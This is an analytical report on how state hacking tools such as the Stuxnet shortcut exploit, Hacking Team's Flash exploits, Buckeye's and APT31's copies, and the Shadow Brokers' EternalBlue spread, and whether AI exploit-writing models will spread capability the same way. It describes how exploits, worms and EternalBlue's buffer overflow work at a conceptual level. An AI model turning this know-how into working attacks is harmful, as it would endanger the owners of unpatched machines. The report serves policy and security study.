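# Leaked state cyber weapons as a precedent for the spread of AI hacking capability

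## Exploits, the people who use them, and the argument from leaks

A state cyber weapon is a hacking tool that a government builds, usually in secret, for spying or sabotage. Such tools sometimes reach outsiders. In the best-known case, an anonymous group called the Shadow Brokers published tools from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying agency, in April 2017. Within eleven weeks, attackers had used the leaked code in two of the most damaging cyberattacks on record, WannaCry (May 2017) and NotPetya (June 2017). Writers on AI now cite the case as a precedent, arguing that AI will give many people a hacking ability that only a few states used to have.

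Baram noted in *The Theft and Reuse of Advanced Offensive Cyber Weapons*, about a year after the attacks, that North Korea had launched WannaCry and Russia had launched NotPetya. Ordinary criminals also used the leaked tools, but not for these two attacks.

### The basic terms

Suppose a company sells a program that lets the computers in an office share a printer. The program receives messages over the network, and because of a programming mistake, it accepts one kind of malformed message that it should reject. This mistake is a vulnerability, a flaw in software that an attacker can use.

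Years later someone notices the flaw and writes a short piece of code that sends the malformed message in a way that makes the printing program carry out her instructions. Her code is an exploit. Finding the flaw and writing the exploit are separate jobs that need different skills, as Halstead and Righetti explain in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (2026), a study for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit research organisation. Attackers often have to chain several exploits together to get as far as they want.

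Until the company fixes the flaw, the flaw and the exploit are both called zero-days. The company fixes it by releasing a patch, a software update that removes the vulnerability. A patch protects only the machines on which it is installed. An office that delays the update is still exposed, and attackers now know that there was a flaw to fix.

Once inside, the intruder is limited by privileges, the permissions a computer grants to each user and program. If the printing program runs in a sealed-off area with very few privileges, she gets little more than the print queue. An ordinary user's privileges let her read or encrypt that user's files, and an administrator's usually let her reach the backups too. The payload is the part of her malware that does the harm. In ransomware it encrypts files so the attacker can demand money to unlock them, and in spyware it copies files and sends them out.

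So far she has had to attack each office herself. Suppose she adds code that searches for other machines running the same printing program and sends each one the same message. She now has a worm, malware that copies itself from machine to machine without a person directing each step. Many early worms travelled by email and needed the victim to open an attachment, but others, like this one, spread without the victim doing anything.

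### What makes an exploit elite

Most exploits would work poorly in a worm. Halstead and Righetti use the term "elite exploit" for one that would work well. It must work without any action by the user, let the attacker run code of her choice remotely, give her administrator privileges or higher, and work against more than 10 million systems. The printer exploit would qualify if the program were popular enough and ran with high privileges. An exploit that infects people when they visit a malicious web page would not qualify, because they have to visit the page. An exploit that only raises the privileges of an intruder who is already inside a system would not qualify either.

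Each condition matters to a worm. A worm that needs people to click spreads slowly, and defenders can warn them not to. Without high privileges, it may be unable to destroy backups. Halstead and Righetti allow that an attacker might succeed without an elite exploit, for instance by combining many weaker ones aimed at less common software. An elite exploit is therefore the best-understood path to a destructive worm, but it may not be the only one.

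Elite exploits are rare and expensive. By Halstead and Righetti's preliminary count, about four were discovered in real attacks between 2020 and 2024, and about five in 2025 alone. Brokers sell them for $1 million to $7 million each, while a payload like those of 2017 sells for about $1,000.

### Who the attackers are

Halstead and Righetti sort attackers into five threat-actor classes, TA1 to TA5, by the largest operation each could mount. They took the underlying levels from earlier work at the think tank RAND. Actors in a higher class can also do everything that those in lower classes can.

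| Class | Largest operation it could mount | Examples | Estimated number |
|---|---|---|---|
| TA1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | About 1 million |
| TA2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| TA3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations | 100 to 1,000 |
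| TA4 | A hundred people, one year, up to $10 million, with state resources | North Korea, Iran | 10 to 50 |
| TA5 | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion, with state resources | The United States, China, Russia | About 5 |

The numbers in the last column come from a survey of about twenty people, so they are only order-of-magnitude estimates. The scale also treats each state as a single actor and everyone in a class as equally able, which puts North Korea level with Iran and China level with the United States. Even so, the pattern in the table explains most of the worry about AI. A few dozen states have serious hacking programmes, while there are tens of thousands of lone professionals. A capability that moved from the bottom two rows to the second would be available to hundreds or thousands of times as many actors.

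Prices suggest that hobbyists and lone professionals could not yet write elite exploits at the time of the study. If they could, Halstead and Righetti argue, so many sellers would appear that the market would collapse. Governments' willingness to pay millions also suggests that these exploits are hard even for states to make.

### How a state's tool reaches other people

Diffusion is the spread of a capability, by any route, from the few actors who first had it. Exploits spread by five main routes, which differ in who gets the tool and whether the software's maker finds out.

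A leak makes a secret tool public. Rival states, criminals and hobbyists all get it on the same day, and so does the maker of the software it attacks, who can start work on a patch. Baram doubted that governments could prevent leaks altogether, because intelligence agencies rely on many contractors, any of whom might steal or mishandle what they see.

Selling an exploit limits it to buyers who can pay, but it also keeps the flaw secret, so the flaw goes unpatched. Exploit brokers such as Zerodium and Crowdfense buy exploits from the people who write them and resell them, usually to governments. Commercial surveillance vendors such as NSO Group and Intellexa sell governments spyware together with the exploits that install it. Their customers pay roughly $100,000 to $800,000 for each infected device, according to Halstead and Righetti, and can use the exploit but don't receive its code.

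An exploit can be captured because using it means sending it to someone else's computer, and the owner may be watching. Symantec's *Buckeye* describes a Chinese espionage group that was using NSA tools in March 2016, more than a year before the Shadow Brokers published their main cache. Symantec could not establish how the group got the tools, but thought it most likely that the group had rebuilt them from traces in recorded network traffic, perhaps after watching an American attack.

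A second Chinese group, APT31, copied another American exploit in 2014, and Check Point Research found strong evidence that the group had the actual program files. Check Point's *Jian* lists three ways APT31 might have obtained them: during an American operation against a Chinese target, during an American operation on a third party's network that APT31 was also monitoring, or by breaking into the Americans' own infrastructure. The exploit was not an elite one, since it only raised an intruder's privileges on a machine already under attack.

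Captured exploits can spread further if the people who catch them publish what they found. Buchanan's *How States Drive the Diffusion of Cyber Capabilities* describes a 2013 case in which intruders, whom some analysts believed were working for a state, attacked visitors to a US Department of Labor web page. After defenders spotted the exploit, other people added it to exploit kits, which package ready-made exploits for attackers who lack the skill to write their own. Microsoft issued a patch, but many users were slow to install it. Buchanan cites research that found attacks on a vulnerability become five times as frequent once it is public.

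A patch can reveal the flaw it fixes. Through what security researchers call reverse engineering, an attacker can compare the program before and after the update, see which code changed, work out what was wrong with the old version, and write an exploit for it. The exploit doesn't work against people who have updated, so its value depends on how many have not.

Finally, two people can find the same flaw independently. How often this happens matters to governments, because a flaw that others are unlikely to find looks safe to keep secret. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws last long enough, the US government's review process would seldom favour telling the maker.

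Published estimates of how often someone else finds the same vulnerability disagree. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied exploits that belonged to a private research group. Ablon's Black Hat slides, *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, give an average life of 6.9 years for a zero-day and a 5.7 per cent chance each year that someone else finds it. Schneier on Security's *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017) reports that in a different dataset, of more than 4,300 vulnerabilities, 15 to 20 per cent were found at least twice within a year. The two datasets differ in kind, because the larger one includes ordinary flaws in products such as Android and the Chrome browser, and Ablon warned that the result depends heavily on the period examined. Even at the lower rate, a steady 5.7 per cent a year, outsiders would find about a third of a secret stockpile within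 seven years.

Some state capabilities hardly spread by any of these routes. Buchanan's examples are operations that need a telephone company's cooperation, agents on the ground, or a physical copy of the target to test the attack on. Exploits for common software need none of these, which is why they make up most of the capabilities that have spread.

### The argument from precedent

Baram made an early form of the argument in 2018. Stolen tools spare an attacker a long and costly research effort, and so, Baram suggested, weaker states and even non-state groups might come to cause damage on a global scale. By 2026 commentators were applying the same history to AI. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos*, recalled the Shadow Brokers when the AI company Anthropic withheld a model with strong hacking skills, and an article in War on the Rocks did likewise.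 Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. A state had a capability that others lacked.
2. A leak gave it to them.
3. They then did damage they could not otherwise have done.
4. AI will hand comparable capability to many more people.

The conclusion is that the world should expect damage of that kind, or worse. This depends on an unstated premise that some of the new holders will want to cause such damage. The premise has some historical support. Halstead and Righetti note that between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected anywhere from thousands to tens of millions of systems.

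In the Chinese cases, at least two foreign groups had some of the NSA's tools before the leak, which already counts against a strict reading of premise 1. The sections on earlier reuse and on the Shadow Brokers test premises 1 and 2, and the section on exploits sold, stolen and resold compares the leak with later cases.

Premise 3 is harder to settle. Halstead and Righetti offer two readings of 2017. In the first, North Korea or Russia had no elite exploits until the leak supplied them. In the second, they had some but were saving them for espionage, and the leak gave them one they didn't need to save, because it was public and Microsoft had already issued a patch. Halstead and Righetti do not choose between the readings, though they think Russia could probably make its own elite exploits and North Korea probably could not. If the second reading is right, the leak did more to spare a state's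 own exploits than to expand what the state could do.

It also matters who the attackers were. The article in War on the Rocks describes the NSA's tools as becoming WannaCry and NotPetya, which leaves out the people who built the worms. Anyone could download the leaked code, including the million or so hobbyists at the bottom of the scale, but two states turned it into the worms. Halstead and Righetti infer that most or all of the non-state actors who wanted to release something as damaging could not do so in the month or two after the leak. Fortune (2017) reported in May of that year that criminals were adapting other tools from the cache and selling them on underground forums, apparently with less damage than WannaCry. The sections on the two worms, criminal use and the cost of the attacks discuss premise 3.

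Premise 4 rests on AI models from 2025 and 2026 that find and write exploits. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld, turned flaws in Firefox into 181 usable attacks, compared with two for its predecessor. Charlie Eriksen, a security researcher whom Nolan interviewed, thought that anyone with a computer could now build powerful attack tools quickly and without much expertise. By September 2026, Google was warning that AI gave poorly resourced attackers the reach of a state (Townsend, *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, 2026).

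*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) states the premise more conditionally. The gap between the strongest and weakest attackers narrows if AI tools can discover new vulnerabilities and become widespread, but it could stay wide if the best tools remain available to only a few.

The meaning of "comparable" in premise 4 is also unclear. The Shadow Brokers released a fixed set of exploits that became less useful as people patched their machines, whereas an AI model that writes exploits can keep producing new ones. Steve Blank's *Anthropic Mythos* argues that this makes AI the worse problem, because defenders could absorb past leaks one at a time and then recover. But defenders can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do, which no leak helped them do. This report tests premise 4 in the sections on AI models and on how far their spread resembles a leak. The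 section on forecasts covers how much damage would follow if the premise held.

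## Earlier reuse of state exploits, 2010 to 2016

By the time the Shadow Brokers published the NSA's tools in 2017, others had been reusing government exploits for at least seven years. Criminals copied one from the Stuxnet worm in 2010 and took more from a hacked Italian spyware company in 2015. Two Chinese groups also copied exploits from the NSA and used them against their own targets.

### Stuxnet's shortcut exploit

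Stuxnet was a worm designed to sabotage uranium enrichment in Iran, and most researchers attribute it to the United States and Israel. VirusBlokAda, an antivirus company in Belarus, found two samples of it on 17 June 2010. According to Krebs on Security's *Experts Warn of New Windows Shortcut Flaw* (2010), the worm could infect a fully patched Windows 7 computer if its user merely viewed the contents of an infected USB drive.

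The worm relied on a flaw in how Windows handled shortcuts, the small files that show an icon and point to a program. When Windows displayed a folder containing a specially made shortcut, it ran the attacker's code, even if the user didn't click on the shortcut and had switched off Autoplay, the feature that opens newly connected drives. The flaw, catalogued as CVE-2010-2568, affected every version of Windows then in common use.

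Hofman (2010), in *LNK by any other name*, dated the first known attacks to about 14 July, possibly earlier, and told readers to expect more until Microsoft issued a patch. Copying had already begun. Harley's *Chim Chymine* (2010) reports that on 20 July the laboratory of the antivirus company ESET saw several simple worms whose writers were experimenting with shortcut files. Two days later, ESET's *New malicious LNKs here we go* (2010) described two malware families that used Stuxnet's exploit. Chymine was new and installed a program that recorded the victim's keystrokes, while the other was an older worm to which someone had added the exploit as another way to spread. By 26 July, F-Secure had found the exploit in samples of Sality, a widespread virus, and Zeus, a well-known botnet. Criminals had therefore adopted the exploit within about five weeks of Stuxnet's discovery and little more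 than a week after the first publicity.

The criminals' copies were crude. *LNK Vulnerability* (2010), by Sean at F-Secure, reported that the criminals were attaching new payloads to the same basic method rather than writing new versions of the exploit, so antivirus programs that recognised the method caught most of the copies. Chymine could not spread by itself. The Zeus sample arrived in a fake Microsoft email and worked only if the victim opened a password-protected file and copied part of its contents to a particular place on the disk. Sean did not expect it to do well.

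ESET's researchers thought the copiers wanted revenue, which explains why they took only the shortcut exploit from Stuxnet. The exploit could deliver any payload to almost any Windows computer. Stuxnet's own payload looked for Siemens software that controls industrial machinery, which most computers didn't have, and criminals had no obvious way to make money from damaging centrifuges. ESET judged that Stuxnet itself threatened home users no more than ordinary malware did, and that the danger to them came from the Windows flaw.

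Stuxnet's developers had also signed one of its components with digital certificates stolen from two hardware makers, Realtek and JMicron, so that Windows would accept it as legitimate. The copiers could not do the same, because a signed file does not contain the secret key needed to sign another one, and VeriSign soon revoked both certificates.

On 2 August 2010, according to Dark Reading's *Stuxnet exploits still alive well*, Microsoft patched a Windows vulnerability that Stuxnet had used, but the exploit circulated for years afterwards. Kaspersky's *The echo of Stuxnet* reports that the company's products detected it more than 50 million times, on more than 19 million computers, between November 2013 and June 2014. About 64 per cent of the detections were on Windows XP, and 42 per cent were in Vietnam, where XP was still common.

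A detection in these figures means that Kaspersky's software found the exploit on a customer's machine and usually stopped the attack, not that the machine was infected. SecurityWeek's *Four-Year Old Flaw Exploited by Stuxnet Still Targeted* added that the detections might not all be separate attacks. Malware that uses the exploit keeps copying itself across a network, so one infected office could produce many detections.

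Kaspersky's later *Attacks with Exploits* counted users instead. Among users who encountered any exploit, 27 per cent encountered this exploit in 2015 and 24.68 per cent did in 2016. Applied to the company's totals, those shares come to about 1.5 million and 1.1 million people. The exploit topped Kaspersky's list in both years, five and six years after the patch.

Governments and their suppliers reused the exploit too. The same study traces it to 2008, when the Equation Group used it in an earlier worm called Fanny. The Equation Group is Kaspersky's name for hackers whom researchers identify with the NSA. After Stuxnet, the exploit turned up in Gauss, a state-sponsored spying program aimed at people in the Middle East, and in spyware from the Italian company Hacking Team, which used it to spread by USB drive.

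### The Hacking Team leak

Hacking Team was a commercial surveillance vendor whose customers included some repressive governments. On 5 July 2015, an intruder published more than 400 gigabytes of its files, including internal messages, customer names and exploits. At least two of the exploits attacked flaws unknown to Adobe in its Flash Player, then a common browser add-on for video and animation.

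The first Flash exploit was a demonstration that only opened the computer's calculator, but it came with a long set of instructions. Word of the exploit was circulating by Monday afternoon, according to a news report carried by Vulners (2015), and someone soon built it into Metasploit, a widely used toolkit for testing security. Malwarebytes' *Hacking Team Leak Exposes New Flash Player Zero Day* (2015) predicted on Tuesday that criminals would add it to exploit kits.

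Exploit kits added Hacking Team's leaked Flash exploit before Adobe released a patch on Wednesday 8 July 2015. SecurityWeek named Angler, Neutrino and Nuclear as the first three kits, so adoption took two to three days from the leak. F-Secure's records show attacks on Flash rising from 6 July, and *Hacking Team 0-day Flash Wave with Exploit Kits* (Patricia, 2015) listed three more kits a week later. Trend Micro's *Hackers-for-Hire Hacked, Exploit Kits Get Updated with Leaked Zero-Day* reported that one payload was the ransomware CryptoWall 3.0. Malwarebytes, quoted in Security Affairs' *Hacking Team exploits in the wild*, called the kits' adoption of the exploit one of the fastest such cases on record and suggested that Hacking Team's instructions had helped.

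The second Flash exploit sat among 400 gigabytes of files in the same public archive for five days before anyone drew attention to it, on Friday 10 July. Malwarebytes' *Another Hacking Team Flash Player 0day Uncovered (UPDATED)* (2015) recorded its appearance in exploit kits: Angler on 11 July, Neutrino on the 13th, RIG on the 14th and Magnitude on the 15th. Finding the exploit took longer than adding it to a kit, a step that had taken "a matter of hours" according to a post by Kafeine, a French researcher who tracked exploit kits, reproduced in ZeusNews' *2015-07-11* (2015).

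Patching helped more quickly than it had with Stuxnet's exploit. F-Secure saw attacks fall off about two days after Adobe fixed the first flaw, though Angler's rose again once its operators had the second exploit. A kit infects people who visit a web page, so its continued spread depends on new visitors who have not updated. Malware that uses the shortcut exploit can keep copying itself around a neglected network without further action by its authors. That may be why more than three times as many Kaspersky users encountered the shortcut exploit in 2015 as encountered exploits of any kind from Angler and Neutrino combined.

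Espionage groups moved as fast as the criminals. Kaspersky found that Sofacy, a Russian-speaking group also known as APT28 or Fancy Bear, had rewritten the first Flash exploit and used it within 24 hours of the leak. Sofacy had built the other five of the six zero-days it used in four months that year, so it did not depend on leaks for its exploits. The case fits one of Halstead and Righetti's interpretations of the events of 2017, that the leak let a state save its own exploits.

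Shadowserver's *The Italian Connection* describes at least two tools that an unknown developer had made for generating attacks with the leaked Flash exploits. Several espionage operators, believed to be in China, used these tools. One competent supplier could therefore equip several groups, each of which needed less skill than the supplier.

At least one attacker had the first exploit before the leak. Infosecurity Magazine's *Leaked Hacking Team Flaw Used in Attacks Before Sunday Doxing* reported that Trend Micro saw someone use it against a target in South Korea in late June 2015. The code was similar to the leaked version, and SecurityWeek's *Hacking Team’s Flash Player Zero-Day Spotted in Attacks Prior to Breach* relayed Trend Micro's view that the attacker probably had access to Hacking Team's products. If so, this was an ordinary use of a sold exploit. The leak then made the exploit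 available to people who had never been customers.

### Buckeye and the recorded attack

Buckeye, the Chinese espionage group that had NSA tools before the Shadow Brokers' leak, combined two of them, an exploit for a flaw in Windows network file sharing and a backdoor called DoublePulsar. The backdoor lets an intruder run further code on a machine she has already entered. Symantec traced the first attack, on a target in Hong Kong, to 31 March 2016. An hour later the group attacked an educational institution in Belgium. Attacks in Luxembourg, the Philippines and Vietnam followed in 2017. Symantec thought the aim was to steal information. CBS News quoted Eric Chien, a security director at Symantec, as saying the company had never seen such a case before.

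The Shadow Brokers could not have been the source, because Buckeye was using the tools before they published anything in August 2016. Buckeye's copy of DoublePulsar also included code for newer versions of Windows that was missing from the copy the Shadow Brokers later released. It is less clear how Buckeye got the tools.

*UPSynergy* (Lechtik and Grossman 2019), a Check Point study, found evidence for Symantec's theory that Buckeye had rebuilt the exploit from a recording of an NSA attack. When two computers exchange files, their messages carry identifying numbers that normally change from one connection to the next. In Buckeye's tool, several of these numbers were fixed. The tool also contained unused scraps of messages, with numbers close to the fixed ones, and what looked like a computer's name. All this makes sense if the programmers were copying recorded traffic.

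Lechtik and Grossman's other main argument is that Buckeye would not have gone to the trouble of finding its own zero-day if it had had the NSA's files. The exploit Buckeye copied did not work on newer versions of Windows. The NSA had solved this problem with a second exploit, but Buckeye used the zero-day it had found. Symantec similarly noticed that Buckeye never used the program that NSA operators used to control their tools.

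This evidence is circumstantial, and Lechtik and Grossman accept that they "can't prove this beyond any doubt". Symantec considered two other explanations, that Buckeye took the tools from a badly secured NSA server or that an insider passed them on, and found less support for both. Symantec also thought the original American developers might have written an extra layer of code that disguised Buckeye's DoublePulsar, while Lechtik and Grossman attribute that layer to Buckeye.

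Lechtik and Grossman judged that, if the recording theory is right, Buckeye got its exploit for a fraction of what the original had cost. Few other groups could have done the same. Buckeye had to work out undocumented parts of several versions of Windows, and it had been using zero-days since 2010. Once built, though, its copy could spread to other groups. Buckeye's known activity stopped in mid-2017, but Symantec saw attackers using the tool with different malware until at least September 2018. Symantec could not tell whether Buckeye had passed the tool to another group or was still using it. It took Microsoft until March 2019 to patch the zero-day that Buckeye had added.

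### Jian and the copied files

The evidence of copying is stronger for APT31, a different Chinese group. The NSA's exploit, code-named EpMe, existed by 2013. Check Point Research compared it with Jian, the Chinese version, and found that the two laid out their data in memory in the same way. They also shared several choices that had no effect on whether the exploit worked, including a pair of characters that readers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean all found meaningless. These shared choices suggest copying because two teams that found the same flaw independently would be unlikely to make them both.

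The comparison also indicates that APT31 copied the NSA. Jian contained instructions for Windows 2000, a version that never had the flaw. The NSA's programmers included them because they had built EpMe from parts shared with another exploit that did work on Windows 2000. APT31 had no reason to add them, and Check Point concluded that its programmers had copied code they did not fully understand. They had also left in a note that misidentified the type of flaw. The earliest date stamp in Jian is 27 October 2014, at least a year after the NSA's version.

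The NSA and APT31 could still both have copied from an unknown third party, though Check Point found no trace of one and thought this unlikely. Date stamps can also be forged. The match with the NSA's files shows that APT31 had them, but not where it got them.

The security team of Lockheed Martin, the American defence company, caught Jian and reported it to Microsoft, which patched the flaw in March 2017. Check Point took Lockheed Martin's report as a hint that APT31 had attacked an American target. For more than two years, the Chinese group had a working exploit for a flaw that the NSA had known about and Microsoft had not fixed.

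### How the cases compare

| Case | Route | Delay | Who reused it | What they reused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, 2010 | Defenders caught the worm and its method became public | About five weeks from discovery, just over a week from publicity | Criminals, later also spies and a spyware vendor | The shortcut exploit, with new payloads |
| Hacking Team, first Flash exploit, 2015 | Leak | 24 hours for Sofacy, two to three days for exploit kits | Criminals and several espionage groups | The exploit, with new payloads |
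| Hacking Team, second Flash exploit, 2015 | Leak | Six days from the leak, one day from its discovery in the files | Criminals and several espionage groups | The exploit, with new payloads |
| Jian, 2014 | Capture of the program files | At least a year after the original, time since capture unknown | APT31 | An exploit that raises an intruder's privileges |
| Buckeye, 2016 | Capture, probably from recorded traffic | Unknown, but a year before the Shadow Brokers' main release | Buckeye, and possibly a second group | A rebuilt network exploit and the DoublePulsar backdoor |

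In the table, criminals reused exploits only in cases where the method had become public. They did so quickly, because they had little to do beyond attaching a payload. State-linked groups made the two captures and kept what they captured to themselves. Outsiders learned of Jian in 2017 and of Buckeye's tool in 2018.

The exploits that criminals picked up in these years were also not elite in Halstead and Righetti's sense, since a user had to open a folder or visit a web page. Buckeye's exploit came much closer, because it ran code remotely with the highest privileges and needed nothing from the user. However, Microsoft said that only someone able to log in could exploit the flaw that Buckeye had added.

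## The Shadow Brokers leak and how EternalBlue worked, 2016 to 2017

In August 2016, a few months after Buckeye's first known attack with NSA tools, the Shadow Brokers announced that they had NSA tools too. They tried to sell them for eight months, then published them for free. Their release of 14 April 2017 included EternalBlue, the exploit that WannaCry and NotPetya used to spread.

### From the auction to the April release

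The Shadow Brokers published their first post on the code-sharing site GitHub on 13 August 2016. They claimed, in broken English, to have hacked the NSA-linked Equation Group, and they supplied two files. Anyone could open the first, which served as proof that the tools were real. The second needed a password, which the group offered to auction. According to Caudill (2017), the second file held tools for attacking Linux and similar operating systems.

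The free file contained exploits for firewalls, the devices that filter traffic between an organisation's network and the internet. *Hackers Have Allegedly Stolen NSA-Linked 'Cyber Weapons' and Are Auctioning Them Off* (Hackett, 2016) listed the makers as Cisco, Juniper Networks, Fortinet and the Chinese firm Topsec. Experts who examined the code thought it looked authentic. The latest changes to it dated from 2013, and some of the names matched those of NSA programmes that the former contractor Edward Snowden had exposed that year.

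Russo pointed out in an essay on the leak that at least one of the Cisco flaws was new to the public. De Tomas Colatin reports in *The Shadow Brokers publishing the NSA vulnerabilities (2016)* that someone later modified a Cisco exploit named EXTRABACON to work on newer versions of the company's software. The age of the NSA's code therefore protected Cisco's customers less than it seemed to.

Bidders in the auction had to send bitcoin in advance, and the group would keep the losers' money. It could end the bidding whenever it liked. If the bids reached roughly half a billion dollars, it would publish the file. Three days after the post, Hackett found that the group had received about $24. Halstead and Righetti put the eventual total at around $1,000.

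The low bids are weak evidence of what the tools were worth. Halstead and Righetti point out that buyers did not know exactly what they would get, if anything, and that the authorities would have taken an interest in the winner. No one knew that the group had EternalBlue either, and it never put that tool up for sale. Many observers thought the auction was only a way to attract attention.

In January 2017 the group offered individual tools for hundreds of thousands of dollars each. After another poor response, it released some Windows tools for free, though not EternalBlue. It also published screenshots of file names from what it said was the NSA's Windows toolkit. Russo writes that the toolkit in the screenshots included EternalBlue, but Halstead and Righetti write that nobody outside knew the group had EternalBlue until April. Both accounts could be nearly right, because the screenshots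 showed only code names, which would have meant much more to the NSA than to anyone else.

On 8 April the group published the password to the auction file, apparently in protest at a US missile strike on Syria. Clary (2017), in *The Shadow Brokers Dump NSA Trove, Go Out with a Whimper*, thought the affair might be over. On Good Friday, 14 April, the group released its Windows exploits, along with notes on how the NSA had broken into the systems of Middle Eastern banks.

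For about a day, researchers feared that some of the exploits were zero-days. Snowden said the NSA had not warned Microsoft, and Matthew Hickey of the British security firm Hacker House said several of the attacks appeared to have no patch (Washington Times, 2017). In *Shadow Brokers Redux*, Weaver (2017) suggested, only half joking, that Windows users turn off their computers for a few days.

The alarm came from Hickey's tests on machines that had Microsoft's updates up to February but not those for March, according to Engadget's *Microsoft says it already patched 'Shadow Brokers' NSA leaks* (2017). On Saturday morning Microsoft published a list of the leaked exploits, which now has twelve entries. According to Microsoft's *Protecting customers and evaluating risk* (2017), patches already covered nine of them, with some patches dating back to 2008, and the other three did not work on any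 version the company still supported. Microsoft had fixed EternalBlue and three related exploits on 14 March. Weaver added a correction to his article, and Rapid7 (2017) told its customers that none of the exploits was a zero-day.

The leak thus made EternalBlue public one month after Microsoft patched the flaw it exploited, so it worked only on machines whose owners had not installed the update or could not get one. In CISA's *Microsoft Addresses Shadow Brokers Exploits* (2017), US officials reminded users that software that Microsoft no longer supported was at particular risk.

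### Who the Shadow Brokers were

Two years after the leak, The Soufan Center's *When Cyberweapons Escape* (2019) called it unclear whether an insider or a foreign government was responsible.

Many commentators suspected Russia. Weaver called the hackers "probably Russian", and Farrell wrote in *Hackers have just dumped a treasure trove of NSA data* that people widely assumed a link to the Russian government. Farrell thought the likely motive was to damage American relations with allies and technology companies. The first post also appeared during a burst of activity by Guccifer 2.0, an online persona that many believed to be a Russian front. This evidence concerns motive and timing, and Hackett reported that other researchers urged caution.

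Weaver saw a problem with the theory. A spy service that obtains a rival's exploits would normally keep that secret and perhaps use them itself. Publishing them leads to patches, which make the exploits useless to everyone, including the publisher. He saw some value in showing the NSA what its opponent had, but he could not explain why the group also released the tools.

It is also unclear how the group got the tools. The notes on the Middle Eastern banks seem to date from September 2013, after Snowden's disclosures, so Weaver concluded that they came from a separate theft. In 2016 several researchers doubted that anyone had broken into the NSA itself. Claudio Guarnieri, a researcher who studies state hacking, suggested that someone had compromised an outside computer that the NSA used to launch or relay attacks. De Tomas Colatin cites a Reuters report that investigators were examining a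 "mistake" by an NSA operative, which would fit that theory.

In April 2017 the Shadow Brokers correctly identified Jake Williams, a security expert who had written about them, as a former member of the NSA's hacking unit. Williams had not made that job public, according to Star-Advertiser's *Security breach, spilled secrets have shaken NSA to its core*. Tools left on a hacked server would not obviously include the names of former staff, so the group may have had another source as well.

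### How EternalBlue worked

Windows computers share files and printers over a network by exchanging messages in a format called Server Message Block, or SMB. The oldest version, SMBv1, dates from 1983. Microsoft deprecated it in 2014, advising against its use, but most Windows machines could still run it in 2017. Many accepted SMB messages from anywhere on the internet.

An attack with EternalBlue had four stages:

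1. The attacker sent specially made messages to the target's file-sharing service. She did not need a password, and nobody at the other end had to click on anything.
2. The service copied data from these messages into a block of memory that was too small to hold it. The excess spilled into the neighbouring memory and overwrote what was there. Programmers call this error a buffer overflow.
3. By controlling what spilled over, the attacker caused Windows to run code that she had sent.
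4. The service worked inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, so her code ran with system privileges, the highest that Windows grants.

The overflow was hard to control. Overwriting the wrong part of memory crashes the computer, which can alert the victim. A 2019 *New York Times* investigation, reprinted by the NZ Herald, reports that early versions crashed so many machines that NSA staff called the exploit EternalBluescreen, after the blue error screen Windows shows when it fails. They eventually made the exploit reliable. One former NSA hacker compared using it to "fishing with dynamite" because it brought in so much intelligence, according to a press report archived by News Sniffer.

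EternalBlue met all of Halstead and Righetti's conditions for an elite exploit. It needed no action by the user and let an attacker run code remotely with the highest privileges. Before the March patch, it would have worked on about 400 million machines, 40 times their threshold.

EternalBlue also took full control of a computer without needing another exploit, which is unusual now. Halstead and Righetti estimate that an attacker today would probably need a chain of three or four exploits to do the same. They compare it with FORCEDENTRY, an exploit chain that NSO Group used against iPhones. FORCEDENTRY entered through the phone's messaging app, but Apple runs each app in a sealed-off area, so NSO needed a further exploit to escape it and another to take full control.

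After breaking in with EternalBlue, an attacker could install DoublePulsar, the backdoor that Buckeye had also used, and run more code with system privileges without repeating the original attack. Neither tool encrypted or deleted the victim's files. The NSA used the access to spy, but anyone else could use the same backdoor to deliver their own payload, such as ransomware.

### Why FuzzBunch mattered

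Exploits are awkward to use on their own, because someone has to choose the right one for the target's version of Windows, enter the settings and attach the code to run afterwards. The NSA's operators had a program for this named FuzzBunch, which the Shadow Brokers released with the exploits.

Weaver described FuzzBunch as the NSA's equivalent of Metasploit, the toolkit to which Hacking Team's Flash exploit had been added in 2015. He thought it was easy to use and that the group had picked a good day to cause chaos, because novice hackers would have the Easter weekend free to try the tools while many network defenders would be on holiday. Hickey estimated that attackers would need about an hour to download the toolkit and start breaking into Windows machines, according to Engadget's *'Shadow Brokers' dump of NSA tools includes new Windows exploits (updated)* (2017).

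Buckeye probably had to rebuild its exploit from recorded traffic, and it seems never to have had FuzzBunch, the NSA's program for running exploits. After the leak on 14 April, a beginner could start with that program and the NSA's finished exploits. A description of the flaw alone would have helped only people who could write exploits. This case therefore supports the second premise of the argument from precedent, that a leak can pass on a capability, better than any earlier case.

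FuzzBunch helped a person attack machines she had chosen, but to make a worm, she would still have had to write code that found new targets and copied itself to them, and test it well enough that it did not fail early. That extra work is probably part of the reason states, rather than hobbyists, built WannaCry and NotPetya. It did not stop everyone, however. Halstead and Righetti describe EternalRocks, a worm that appeared a month after the leak and used seven of the NSA's tools. It had no destructive payload, and its developer, whose level of skill is unknown, withdrew it within a few weeks after it attracted media attention.

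### What EternalBlue cost to make

Three former NSA operators told the *New York Times* that analysts had spent almost a year finding the flaw and writing the exploit. They did not say how many analysts worked on it, so Halstead and Righetti calculated the cost for teams of one, three and five, assuming a salary of $130,000 a year in 2012 plus 40 per cent for overheads.

| Analysts working for one year | Salaries | Total cost |
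|---|---|---|
| 1 | $130,000 | $182,000 |
| 3 | $390,000 | $546,000 |
| 5 | $650,000 | $910,000 |

By one estimate, EternalBlue cost between $100,000 and $1 million, or about $140,000 to $1.4 million in 2026 dollars. The true figure may be higher, because the estimate leaves out any unsuccessful searches for comparable flaws. Even at the top of the range, the NSA would have paid less than a cent for each machine it could have attacked.

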